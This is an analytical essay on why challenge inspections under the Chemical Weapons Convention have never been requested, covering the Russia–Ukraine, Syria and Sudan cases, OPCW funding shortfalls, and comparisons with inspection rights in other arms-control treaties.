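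No such body had appeared by November 2026, so Ukraine published its own investigation. Quell (2026) notes in the Associated Press article *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* that the investigation was the first to link the weapons to the Russian military. The 79-page report examines only the Illinka attack in detail. The investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows the grenade falling from a drone. They also traced the supply of such grenades from a state-owned arms manufacturer to a military arsenal and then to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*.

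The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's investigators handled samples and digital evidence to its standards, but the conclusion that Russian forces were responsible is Ukraine's. A government that trusts the laboratories but not Ukraine could accept that there was CS in the trench without accepting that Russian forces put it there.

Ukraine has also named individual suspects. In February 2025 its security service accused a Russian colonel, Roman Shkroba, of ordering the use of gas grenades in December 2023. On 19 November 2026 prosecutors named another suspect, Petr Popov, accusing him of ordering attacks in which his troops dropped at least seven grenades near Illinka and a neighbouring village. According to *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026), published in the newsletter Meanwhile in Ukraine, a notice of suspicion is not a conviction and Ukraine may never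 get Popov into a courtroom.

On 25 November officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using toxic chemicals and riot control agents in the war. They said the next steps must include "the identification of perpetrators through the mechanisms of the OPCW", according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia*. The signatories included Ukraine, Britain, Canada, Japan and Sweden, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*. The OPCW already does this for Syria, where a special team names those behind past attacks.

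The statement came during the annual conference of 23 to 27 November. More than 16 months after Ukraine's request, its supporters were still asking for the same thing. As of 26 November, there was no public report of a decision to give the OPCW this task.

### Russia's denials and counter-accusations

Russia denies using banned chemicals and says Ukraine uses them. Vladimir Tarabrin, its permanent representative to the OPCW, dismissed Ukraine's report on chemical incidents as based on "a fabricated publication from a fake and no longer existing Telegram channel", according to TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev's report on chemical incidents if warranted*. He said Russian experts might assess the report later.

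Tarabrin objects to only one part of the evidence, the video. If it were forged, the case against Russian forces would be weaker, but the laboratory results would stand, because the OPCW had confirmed them from the grenade and the soil two years earlier. Still, the video came from a channel that has since disappeared, so it is hard for outsiders to verify, which is a good reason for someone other than Ukraine to examine it.

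Russia has made extensive allegations of its own. In July 2026 Tarabrin told the Council that Ukrainian forces had fired munitions filled with chloropicrin in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April, RIA Novosti reported. He has also accused Ukraine of mining and blowing up tanks of ammonia and acids. At the November conference he said Ukraine's allies were covering up its crimes and supplying chemicals for sabotage, according to TASS's *Kiev's allies cover up its chemical weapons crimes against Russia*. Ukraine says its forces have no riot control agents in service, including gas grenades of the types found at the front.

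The two governments have argued over the visits as well as the chemicals. After the OPCW's third report on Ukraine, in June 2025, Russia's mission complained to TASS that technical assistance does not include interviewing witnesses or conducting an investigation. The next month Russia requested technical assistance under the same clause. Sputnik's *Ukraine Using and Mass Producing Chemical Weapons* (2025) reports that a deputy minister of industry and trade sent the request. According to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*, Tarabrin told the agency at the time that the visit would help investigate the use of chemical weapons in the conflict, which is close to what Russia had just said such a visit could not do.

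Tarabrin has since accused the OPCW of being slow to send its experts to Russia, Казаков (2026) reported in October in *Постпред РФ при ОЗХО упрекнул Украину в нарушении конвенции о запрете химоружия*. A visit would be worthwhile. If Russia handed over samples with a well-documented history, the OPCW could test them as it tested Ukraine's, and other governments would have better evidence than two sets of accusations. But the same limits would apply, since Russia would choose which samples to show, and finding chloropicrin in them would not establish who had fired it.

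### Sanctions and the empty Council seat

A government convinced that another has violated the treaty can punish it without waiting for the OPCW. The United States and Britain have imposed sanctions on Russia's radiological, chemical and biological defence troops and their commander, on Russian defence ministry research centres and on companies involved. The European Union has a separate sanctions scheme for chemical weapons, which it extended in October 2026 until 2031.

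A government can impose sanctions without showing its intelligence to the whole Council or risking an inspection that finds nothing. It decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough, so sanctions are unlikely to persuade anyone who doubted the accusation. They can make chemical weapons more expensive to develop or use, but they do not reveal to other members what the sanctioned state has.

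Members have also kept Russia off the Executive Council. In November 2023 it received 65 votes, one fewer than it needed. It lost again in each of the next three years, with 51 votes in 2025 and 46 in 2026, when Poland received 117 and Estonia 111 (TASS, *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*). After the latest vote, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, said that a state that systematically violates the convention cannot oversee it (Interfax-Ukraine, *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*).

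An election requires no finding of guilt, so members can base their votes on whatever evidence convinces them, or on their view of the war. In 2025, the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* cited both Russia's violations and the opposition of most of its East European neighbours to its candidacy. Russia has lost its vote in the organisation's governing body and some prestige, but it remains a member of the convention with the same duties, including accepting a challenge inspection.

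Tarabrin complained after the 2026 election that countries with shared military and political interests now hold more than a third of the Council's seats, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*. If he is right, those countries could vote together to ensure that a challenge inspection of Russia went ahead. Blocking an inspection takes 31 of the Council's 41 votes, and they would hold at least 14, leaving at most 27 for the other members. Fear of losing a Council vote therefore can't explain why none of them has requested an inspection.

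### What samples from the scene miss

The evidence in all these cases comes mainly from places where someone used a chemical or from people it harmed. This evidence can identify the chemical, but it gives much less information about how much more of it exists, where the attacker keeps it and whether anyone is still making it. Inspectors could investigate those questions only at a suspected factory, laboratory or store.

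In the dispute over Ukraine, not knowing where to look is a weaker excuse for not requesting an inspection than it was when the United States accused Iran. In 2025 Ukraine publicly named two Russian institutes of applied chemistry that it said produced the RG-Vo gas grenades found at the front. Its 2026 investigation traced the grenades through a military arsenal. The American and British sanctions lists also include Russian defence research centres. Any of these could be the site of a challenge inspection, which Ukraine and all its allies have the right to request.

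But an inspection would do little to prove Ukraine's main complaint. Because police may use tear gas, a production line for CS grenades would not be a violation, and Russia could say it was supplying riot police. Records of deliveries from the arsenal to front-line units would be much harder to explain, but Russia could easily remove them in the five days or so before inspectors got in. Nothing in a Russian factory would establish who flew the drone at Illinka either. Asking the OPCW to identify those responsible is therefore a reasonable choice for Ukraine, and not only because it avoids a confrontation.

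The nerve-agent attacks are better suited to a challenge inspection. Police have no use for Novichok, and the convention allows members only small, declared quantities of the most dangerous agents for purposes such as testing protective equipment. An undeclared laboratory making it would be strong evidence of a violation. But poisoning one person takes very little nerve agent, and the work could fit into a few rooms, so inspectors would need to know which rooms to search.

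The substitutes for an inspection are least useful in Sudan. The Sudanese armed forces are accused of using chemical weapons inside the country, so the accused government controls the scene of the alleged attacks and would itself have to invite a technical assistance visit. No friendly government can collect samples there and pass them on openly, as Ukraine's can, unless a victim or a sample leaves the country.

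Other governments have instead urged Sudan to investigate itself. Britain said in late 2025 that Sudan had committed to a thorough investigation and that it expected the results soon. In October 2026 it called on Sudan to complete the work, and in November it again asked for an investigation, one that was "thorough, transparent, impartial and credible". A government may investigate its own army honestly, particularly if it wants to blame a few officers, or it may promise an inquiry to gain time. Outsiders cannot tell which it is doing until it shares its findings.

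A challenge inspection would not require Sudan's invitation, but the requesting state would have to name a site. Dallafior complained that members had sent her staff no detailed information, which suggests that they either don't know of a site or are unwilling to reveal it.

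## Whether an unused inspection right still deters

The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention included challenge inspections partly to discourage violations. Tucker describes them as a "safety net" meant to detect secret weapons work at undeclared sites and so deter states from starting it. In principle, the threat of an inspection could deter violators even if no state ever requested one.

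In January 2002, John Bolton defended challenge inspections as "a deterrent to would-be violators" as well as a way to establish facts. On this view, a government planning a secret nerve-agent plant must consider that any of the 192 other members might notice it and send inspectors within days.

Other experts think disuse has weakened the threat. Tucker reports that some officials and outside analysts feared in 2002 that challenge inspections would lose all credibility, and with it their deterrent effect, unless a state soon requested one. Participants in his workshop called the first request "long overdue". Greengarden, who was a law student at Georgetown University when he wrote *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, agrees that the procedure can deter only if members show they are willing to use it.

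The two sides disagree about how likely violators think an inspection is. Take again a violator that would lose 100 points if caught and faces inspectors with a 30% chance of finding proof, so that it would lose 30 points on average from an inspection. If a secret stockpile were worth 10 points to it, the threat would deter it only if it thought the chance of an inspection was above about 33%. If the stockpile were worth 1 point, a chance of about 3% would be enough. An unused right might therefore still deter governments with little interest in chemical weapons after it had stopped deterring those that badly wanted them.

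### Why the lack of requests does not settle the question

The number of inspection requests depends on how many violations occur, how many of them other governments detect, and how often those governments are willing to demand an inspection. There will be no requests if the threat of inspection deters every violation, or if violations are common but no government is willing to request one.

The lack of requests makes it unlikely that governments have both detected many violations and been very willing to demand inspections. If they had detected ten violations and had a 50% chance of requesting an inspection each time, the chance of no requests at all would be about 0.1%. If they had a 10% chance each time, it would be about 35%. But we can't tell from the record whether violations were rare or governments were unwilling to request inspections.

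Finding out requires a case in which other evidence establishes that a member broke the convention. The American accusations against Iran don't help, because nobody inspected the suspected sites. Syria is a much better test, because inspectors documented its violations and its accusers had less to lose than most. Their relations with the Syrian government were already very bad, and Greengarden points out that they could make a case from thousands of public videos of attacks, without revealing their intelligence sources.

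### Syria joins the convention

Syria acknowledged having chemical weapons in July 2012, during its civil war, and promised not to use them against its own people. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people, according to the US government. President Bashar al-Assad's government blamed the rebels. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, urged Assad to avoid the strikes by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined on 14 September.

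Two weeks later, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to give inspectors "immediate and unfettered access" to any site. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the last of the declared stock left the country in June 2014. One inspector told the BBC that everything the inspectors knew about had been removed or destroyed, but they knew only what Syria had told them.

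Attacks continued. Greengarden cites researchers who counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the war and attributed about 98% of them to Assad's government. The OPCW and the United Nations responded with several teams and procedures, each with a different task:

| Team or procedure | What it tried to establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration Assessment Team | Whether Syria had declared everything | Syria could delay talks and restrict visits |
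| Fact-Finding Mission | Whether an attack involved toxic chemicals | It could not name the attacker |
| Joint UN and OPCW team | Who carried out attacks | Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017 |
| Investigation and Identification Team | Who carried out attacks | It had named those responsible in only seven cases by January 2026 |
| Regular inspections of two research sites | Whether the sites were doing banned work | Syria knew the sites and dates in advance |

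The OPCW created the Fact-Finding Mission in 2014. Greengarden thinks it did so to avoid waiting for Syria to request an investigation of attacks on its own territory. Other members could have requested a challenge inspection, because Article IX also allows one over the alleged use of chemical weapons, but none did.

The Investigation and Identification Team took over naming attackers after Russia's veto. Members approved its funding in November 2018 and relied on voluntary contributions, according to C&EN's *Effort to eliminate chemical weapons gets budget amid difficult talks* (2018). In 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the Technical Secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused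 of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). That July the Executive Council backed a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions.

In 2021 OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, but this did not make Assad's government more open. In July 2023 the OPCW still could not arrange another round of talks with Syria about its declaration, according to the United Nations' *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Declaration Still Inaccurate, Unfinished*. Syria had also failed to explain the unauthorised movement of cylinders linked to an attack in 2018. Britain told the Security Council that several hundred tons of chemical agent remained unaccounted for.

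### Air strikes in place of an inspection

That attack took place on 7 April 2018 in Douma, one of the last rebel-held areas. It killed about 43 people, and the Fact-Finding Mission later concluded that it involved chlorine. A week after the attack, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons.

Greengarden argues that the governments that launched the strikes should have requested a challenge inspection instead. He reasons that if they knew enough to aim missiles at particular buildings, they could also have given the OPCW the coordinates. An inspection would clearly have been lawful, whereas the legality of the strikes was disputed. The Pentagon called them legitimate and proportionate, but critics including Senator Tim Kaine considered them illegal.

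His main example is Barzah, a research centre near Damascus that was hit by 76 of the missiles. OPCW inspectors had visited it five months earlier and found no scheduled chemicals and no banned activity. Greengarden doubts that the OPCW's visits there were thorough. Syria had ten days' notice of the first visit, in 2017, and then postponed it, citing security. The inspectors arrived more than five weeks after Syria learned they were coming, and they did not see every area.

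A challenge inspection would have had advantages over the visits that the OPCW was already making. It would have cut the notice to about five days, allowed the requesting state to send an observer, and required someone to record the vehicles leaving the site.

Syria's allies might have objected that the accusers had to try consultation first. China, Iran and Russia have interpreted the convention this way. The European Union disagrees, and its reading fits the text better. The EU points out that the drafters softened an earlier "shall" to "should, whenever possible".

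The Executive Council would almost certainly not have blocked a request. Greengarden lists 12 members that would probably have supported one, and 11 are enough to prevent a block. The July 2020 vote strengthens the case, since only 12 of the 41 members failed to support the decision against Syria, far fewer than a block would need.

Greengarden is less convincing on retaliation. He expects the Council to block as frivolous any request Syria made in return. But blocking that request would be just as hard, since Syria's friends would need to keep only 11 members from voting to block it.

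It is also unclear what inspectors could have proved at Barzah. Staff said the centre worked on medicines, and chlorine has many ordinary uses, so a few cylinders would have meant little without evidence that they were intended for attacks. In November 2018, seven months after the strikes, the OPCW detected a Schedule 2 chemical there, which Syria had still not explained by July 2023. The discovery suggests that Barzah deserved closer inspection, but inspectors made it without a challenge inspection.

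Greengarden concedes that Syria might have refused to let inspectors in, and he thinks a refusal would have damaged the procedure for later cases. It would also have been further evidence against Assad, but governments willing to bomb his laboratories were themselves already convinced.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW to find what he had hidden. By January 2026 OPCW teams had visited 23 sites, according to Syria's delegate to the Security Council. They planned to visit all of the more than 100 suspected sites, although mines and other hazards made some of them dangerous.

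The biggest discovery came in May 2026, when the OPCW reported dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets at several "high-priority undeclared locations" (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). They were around Hama, Homs and Latakia (Deutschlandfunk, *Syrien*, 2026). Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions (Karabacak, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*, 2026). The surface-to-surface munitions resembled those used in the 2013 Ghouta attack, which took place before Syria joined the convention. Searchers also found ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it.

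The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria a "momentous discovery", according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June Syria amended its declaration to add another production facility, among other things. Later OPCW inspections confirmed the new information, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Infobae's *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad* (2026). Russia and China supported Syria's progress.

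Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* points out that these 42 bombs were empty. They still counted as chemical weapons because the convention covers munitions designed to carry toxic agents. The OPCW had resolved only 7 of 26 outstanding questions about Syria's declaration, and the other 19 could involve large quantities of agent. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that the new government has handed over more than 100,000 documents. Investigators may find some answers in them.

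### Would a challenge inspection have found more?

A challenge inspection would probably not have found much more than the teams already working in Syria under Assad did. Resolution 2118 had given inspectors at least as much access on paper as a challenge inspection would have. They lacked reliable information about where to look and a government willing to let them look properly, and a challenge inspection would have provided neither.

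The 2025 visits show how hard it is to choose the right site. With the new government's cooperation, inspectors visited 23 places and concluded that at least two of them, about 9%, might have needed to be declared. Good intelligence could have improved those odds, as the discoveries at high-priority sites in May 2026 suggest. But Assad's officials could have moved the weapons several times since 2018, so inspecting the same places that year might have revealed nothing.

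A challenge inspection covers only one requested site and lasts only a few days. At one or two inspections a year, checking 100 sites would take 50 to 100 years. The procedure is better suited to testing a specific suspicion than to searching a country for a hidden arsenal.

A challenge inspection in Syria might have found something if the government requesting it had known of a particular store whose contents were hard to move, and had kept the location secret until the last moment. The inspectors could then have arrived with much less warning than Syria had before the first visit to Barzah, but they would still have depended on Assad's officials to let them in.

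### What Syria shows about deterrence

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention knowing that any member could request a challenge inspection, but Assad's government still submitted a false declaration, hid chemical weapons and carried out chemical attacks. These violations were serious and widely known, yet no member requested a challenge inspection. Successful deterrence alone therefore cannot explain the lack of requests.

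A request for an inspection would probably not have deterred Assad, since the risk of more missile strikes did not. In April 2017, after a sarin attack on Khan Sheikhoun, the United States fired 59 missiles at the Shayrat air base. Aircraft were taking off from the base again within hours, and the Douma attack came a year later.

Greengarden believes the 2018 strikes also failed to deter Assad, but his account, written about a year later, lists no chemical attack after Douma. The larger strikes may have had some effect, or the government may have had less use for chemical weapons after recapturing most rebel areas near the capital.

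The threat of force in 2013 worked better, at least for a time. It helped persuade Assad to give up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, although he kept some weapons. The threat was credible because American forces were ready to act, whereas nobody had ever carried out a challenge inspection. But air strikes would have done Assad far more harm than inspectors could, so the comparison does not show how much credibility alone matters.

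Syria is also an extreme case because Assad was fighting to stay in power and had Russia to protect him at the Security Council. A government at peace, with trade and a reputation to lose, might be easier to deter. Any state that considered a secret programme and decided against it would be a success for deterrence, but outsiders would probably never know.

The case is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that an unused right deters determined violators than for the claim that using the right would have restored its deterrent effect. Still, because nobody requested a challenge inspection in Syria, other governments may reasonably have expected nobody to request one over a smaller or less certain violation.

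### Practice inspections and the wish for a real one

Practice inspections can strengthen the threat by making inspectors better at their work. According to Tucker, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held them by 2002, some with OPCW staff. Greengarden mentions later exercises, including one by the OPCW in 2011 and one at Joint Base Charleston, an American military base, in 2019.

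The 2011 exercise assumed that the host would be uncooperative, which its organisers thought most likely. Even friendly hosts can be difficult. Tucker reports that the opening briefings at American military sites were among the worst in such exercises, because officials tended to tell inspectors as little as possible.

Challenge inspection exercises do not show whether any government would be willing to accuse another, because the host has agreed to take part and nobody risks a diplomatic quarrel. A potential violator might conclude that the OPCW could carry out a real inspection competently and still expect never to face one.

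This is partly why the workshop's participants wanted one or two real inspections a year. At that rate, there would have been roughly 30 to 60 by late 2026. Participants thought that even an inspection without conclusive findings could strengthen deterrence, because it would warn other states that members would not tolerate violations.

But they did not want governments to request inspections over trivial violations. Such requests could make the procedure look like a tool for harassment, and many members would oppose making inspections easier to start.

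A request made to a friendly country, as Asada has suggested, would deter less because it would not show that governments were prepared to confront a hostile state. A first inspection by a poorly prepared team would also be risky, since Tucker warns that a badly run inspection could weaken the convention's credibility.

### An inspectorate short of money

In late 2026 it became uncertain whether the OPCW could pay for a challenge inspection. Members had not paid about €20 million of that year's contributions, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The organisation had also spent its €8 million reserve. Its head, Dallafior, ordered a partial suspension from 1 December and warned that planned operations would stop from 1 January unless members paid their arrears very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения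 операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

The United States was the main cause of the OPCW's shortfall. According to The Straits Times, Greg Koblentz, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, told Reuters that the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution by October. That left €13.6 million unpaid, about two thirds of the shortfall that Dallafior announced in November. Koblentz said the crisis would prevent the OPCW from starting new investigations in Ukraine and Sudan.

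Some governments have given extra money, but much of it is for particular projects. In November 2026 Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 to special funds for work such as the missions in Syria, according to Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026). These contributions do not fill the gap in the general budget, which pays for much of the staff and equipment that a challenge inspection would need.

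During the funding crisis, every member still has a legal right to an inspection, and the Director-General still has a duty to send a team. But inspectors need plane tickets and equipment within hours, and a government that is months behind on its dues may not pay an emergency bill that quickly.

The requesting state could offer to pay for the inspection or lend an aircraft. Tucker says that a member might provide transport if there were broad agreement that the inspection was a good idea. In a bitter dispute, though, the accused state could claim that its accuser had bought the inspection. Poorer members would also find the right harder to use than rich ones.

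Late payment gives the largest contributors an influence over inspections that their votes do not. The United States cannot block a challenge inspection on its own, but its unpaid dues can leave the OPCW without the cash to carry one out, even if it does not intend this. This would matter most if the request concerned an American site.

A single inspection need not be expensive relative to an €83 million budget, because thirty inspectors would be away for perhaps two weeks and most would already be on the payroll. Members could protect the right fairly cheaply by setting aside enough for one or two missions in a contingency fund, as the workshop's participants suggested.

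## Why some other treaties' inspection rights are used

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited long-range nuclear weapons, entered into force in February 2011. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, each country carried out 18 inspections of the other's nuclear sites in the first year, the most the treaty allowed. Missile bases are at least as secret as chemical plants, so a general dislike of foreign inspectors cannot explain why no state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

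### New START's yearly quota

New START gave each country a quota of 18 inspections a year. The US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides these into ten "Type One" inspections, at sites with deployed weapons, and eight "Type Two" inspections, at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Inspectors came at short notice, and their government did not have to claim that anything was wrong.

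The inspectors checked a database of each side's forces, which the two governments updated every six months. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the negotiations, told a Senate committee that each side would know the other could find differences between its reported and actual forces (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*).

Inspecting a small random sample can detect violations fairly well, even if nobody suspects the country beforehand. Suppose a country has put extra warheads on one in ten of its missiles and inspectors check ten missiles at random. The chance that all ten are within the rules is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%, so inspectors would have about a 65% chance of catching the violation. After two years of such checks, that chance would rise to about 88%.

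START I, the 1991 treaty on which New START's verification drew, allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START allowed 18, a drop its critics could point to. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that inspectors now had to cover only 35 sites, all in Russia, compared with 70 in four countries under START I. It quoted Admiral Mike Mullen, then the most senior US military officer, as saying that there would be almost twice as many inspections per facility.

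If each inspection is counted once, the increase was much smaller, from 0.40 to 0.51 inspections per site each year. Mullen's figure holds only if each Type One inspection counts as two, because it could verify data that had required two inspections under START I. Under either count, American inspectors could be expected at an average Russian site about every two years.

By October of New START's second year, the United States had used 14 of its 18 inspections and Russia had used 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

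Russia and the United States paused inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it would not admit inspectors for the time being. It complained that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching American bases. The United States denied this. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later.

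### A challenge inspection that a state may refuse

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990 by the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. It used a passive quota for the number of ground inspections a state had to accept and an active quota for the number it could conduct. The text of the Open Skies Treaty, published by the Government of Canada, defines the two quotas in the same way for unarmed observation flights.

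Most of these inspections took place at declared bases, where the host could not refuse them. But the treaty also had its own form of challenge inspection for undeclared places, with a separate quota. Inspectors could name an area of up to 65 square kilometres almost anywhere on a member's territory within the treaty's zone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*. The maximum area was about 23 times the size of the imaginary chemical complex in the 2002 workshop.

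The inspected state could refuse the inspection, but it then had to give all reasonable assurance that the area contained none of the weapons limited by the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Section VIII. Challenge Inspection Within Specified Areas*, a refused inspection did not count against any quota, and the time lost did not count against the team's permitted stay. The inspectors could then name another area, go to a declared site or end the mission.

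A refusal was therefore a nuisance and perhaps a warning sign, but the treaty set out the next step. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a refusal would itself be a breach, and member states would have to decide how to respond. This stricter rule gives inspectors a stronger claim to enter, but it also makes requesting an inspection more confrontational.

The Vienna Document, a set of political commitments among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, provides a milder inspection right. Under its 2011 edition, a state must accept up to three inspections a year of areas on its territory. Governments have requested these routinely, without accusing the host of anything. But the low limit means that a state that has already received three inspections can refuse any more until January, even if it starts massing troops in June.

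The conflict between Russia and the West has also weakened these arrangements. Russia suspended its participation in the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, after which the NATO members suspended the treaty too. Quotas made inspections routine while governments wanted the treaties to work, but did not keep inspections going when relations collapsed and neighbouring states had the most reason to inspect each other's forces.

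### When an agency asks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can ask for a special inspection without a request from any member. Its standard safeguards agreement allows one when the agency considers that the information it has from a state, including what it has learned from routine inspections, is inadequate. The agency can then seek further information or access to places its routine inspectors do not visit.

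In 1992 the IAEA carried out a special inspection in Romania at the request of the country's new government. The government wanted to reveal undeclared nuclear work done under Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist dictator it had replaced. Nobody had to impose the inspection on the government or accuse it of wrongdoing, so the case is more like the OPCW's work in Syria after Assad than a challenge inspection.

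The IAEA's request for access to sites in North Korea led to a confrontation. The agency's analysis of samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, asked to see two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea refused, calling them military sites. In March it announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the agency's board reported it to the UN Security Council.

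The IAEA's request turned a technical discrepancy into a formal finding against North Korea, and other governments could no longer treat the matter as a private quarrel between the United States and North Korea. But the inspectors did not see the sites. The agency had also relied partly on American satellite photographs, so a government still had to share its intelligence.

The IAEA has been reluctant to demand special inspections. After Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, IAEA inspectors visited the ruins once, and the agency later concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor. Syria refused further access for years. The IAEA reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011 without ever having formally demanded a special inspection.

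### Thailand tries the Mine Ban Convention

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, make or keep anti-personnel landmines. It had 162 members in November 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Under Article 8, a member that doubts another's compliance can send it a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. If the answer does not settle the doubt, the member that asked can take the matter to a meeting of the members. The meeting can send a fact-finding mission to the country for up to 14 days. If the members cannot reach consensus on sending one, a majority of those voting can decide.

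Thailand began this procedure in 2025, after landmines injured its soldiers near the border with Cambodia. It said the mines were new and that Cambodia had laid them on Thai territory. Thailand (2025) told the other members that nobody had used Article 8 before and that it had shown the "utmost restraint" before using it. The Thai government therefore seems to have regarded even a written question through the Secretary-General as a serious step.

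The Secretary-General replied to Thailand on 31 July that he was ready to pass on its request for clarification and invited it to supply more information. The Permanent Mission of Thailand to the United Nations (2025) wrote back on 22 August about explosions on 16 and 23 July. The convention's compliance committee, a small group of members that tries to resolve such matters by dialogue, also talked to both governments.

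Thailand was not satisfied with Cambodia's answers. On 5 December its foreign minister, Sihasak Phuangketkeow, asked the annual meeting in Geneva to support an independent fact-finding mission, which the Secretary-General would help to set up. The Thai delegation showed a video that it said was of Cambodian personnel training to lay mines (Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Minister of Foreign Affairs delivers a statement on the agenda item* (2025)).

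Cambodia replied that it had laid no anti-personnel mines since joining the convention. The Cambodian Mine Action and Victim Assistance Authority's *Statement of Cambodia on request under article 8* (2025) called for a cooperative investigation based on evidence. Thailand's *Right of Reply 2* answered that a government acting in good faith should accept an independent mission.

Both governments said they wanted the facts, but Thailand had proposed a route that depended on persuading Cambodia. It could instead have used Article 8, which allows a majority of the members to authorise a mission over Cambodia's objection. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), the meeting "took note" of the committee's work, a UN briefing and the two governments' views. Thailand said it wanted to depoliticise the dispute, which may be why it preferred the Secretary-General's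 help to a contested vote.

The facts would be worth establishing because mines from earlier wars still contaminate the border and Cambodia has blamed old mines before. After an explosion near a disputed temple, a Cambodian spokesman told The Cambodia Daily that everyone knew the area was mined and that no multilateral fact-finding mission was needed. Experts would have to work out how long a mine had been in the ground and who controlled the area when it was laid.

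The injuries continued, and by February 2026 Thailand was accusing Cambodia of planting mines that had injured 13 soldiers, according to Mine Action Review's *Thailand*. Thailand also used a substitute for a treaty inspection. In June 2026 its army took observers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to the border (The Nation's *Thailand opens border area to ASEAN observers near Preah Vihear* (2026)). The observers could see the place, but Thailand, the accuser, chose the route and briefed them on the alleged use of mines. In November the annual *Landmine Monitor* still treated mine use in the area as reported but not confirmed, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

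Other disputes under the convention have given members little reason to send a mission. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and says Ukraine has since made and used mines, but the dispute is mainly legal. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn from the convention, which frees them to acquire mines openly.

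### A test ban without inspections

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would let a member request an on-site inspection to find out whether another had carried out a nuclear explosion. The treaty is not in force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Nobody can request an inspection yet, so the absence of inspections does not show whether governments would be willing to risk requesting one.

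The negotiators nonetheless settled the inspection procedure in detail. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* even covers when the head of the organisation may waive an inspector's immunity from prosecution. A state requesting an inspection would need approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council, so 22 members could stop it by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Under the chemical convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless its opponents win a vote to stop it.

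### The designs compared

The table includes the chemical convention's challenge inspection for comparison.

| Inspection right | Who starts it | Is an accusation needed? | Quota | Who can block it | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START inspection | Either country | No | 18 a year for each country | Nobody under the rules | 36 in the first year, none after March 2020 |
| Conventional forces inspection in Europe | Any member | No | Yes, different for each member | The host, but only outside declared sites | Regular, though Russia stopped taking part in 2007 |
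| Vienna Document area inspection | Any participating state | Not in practice | A state must accept three a year | Nobody, short of an emergency | Regular in peacetime |
| IAEA special inspection | The agency | The agency must find the state's information inadequate | None | The host, in practice, by refusing | Romania in 1992, and North Korea in 1993 (refused) |
| Mine Ban fact-finding mission | A member, through a meeting | Yes | None | A majority of those voting | None reported by late November 2026 |
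| Test ban on-site inspection | Any member | Yes | None | 22 of 51 Council members, by not voting for it | None, as the treaty is not in force |
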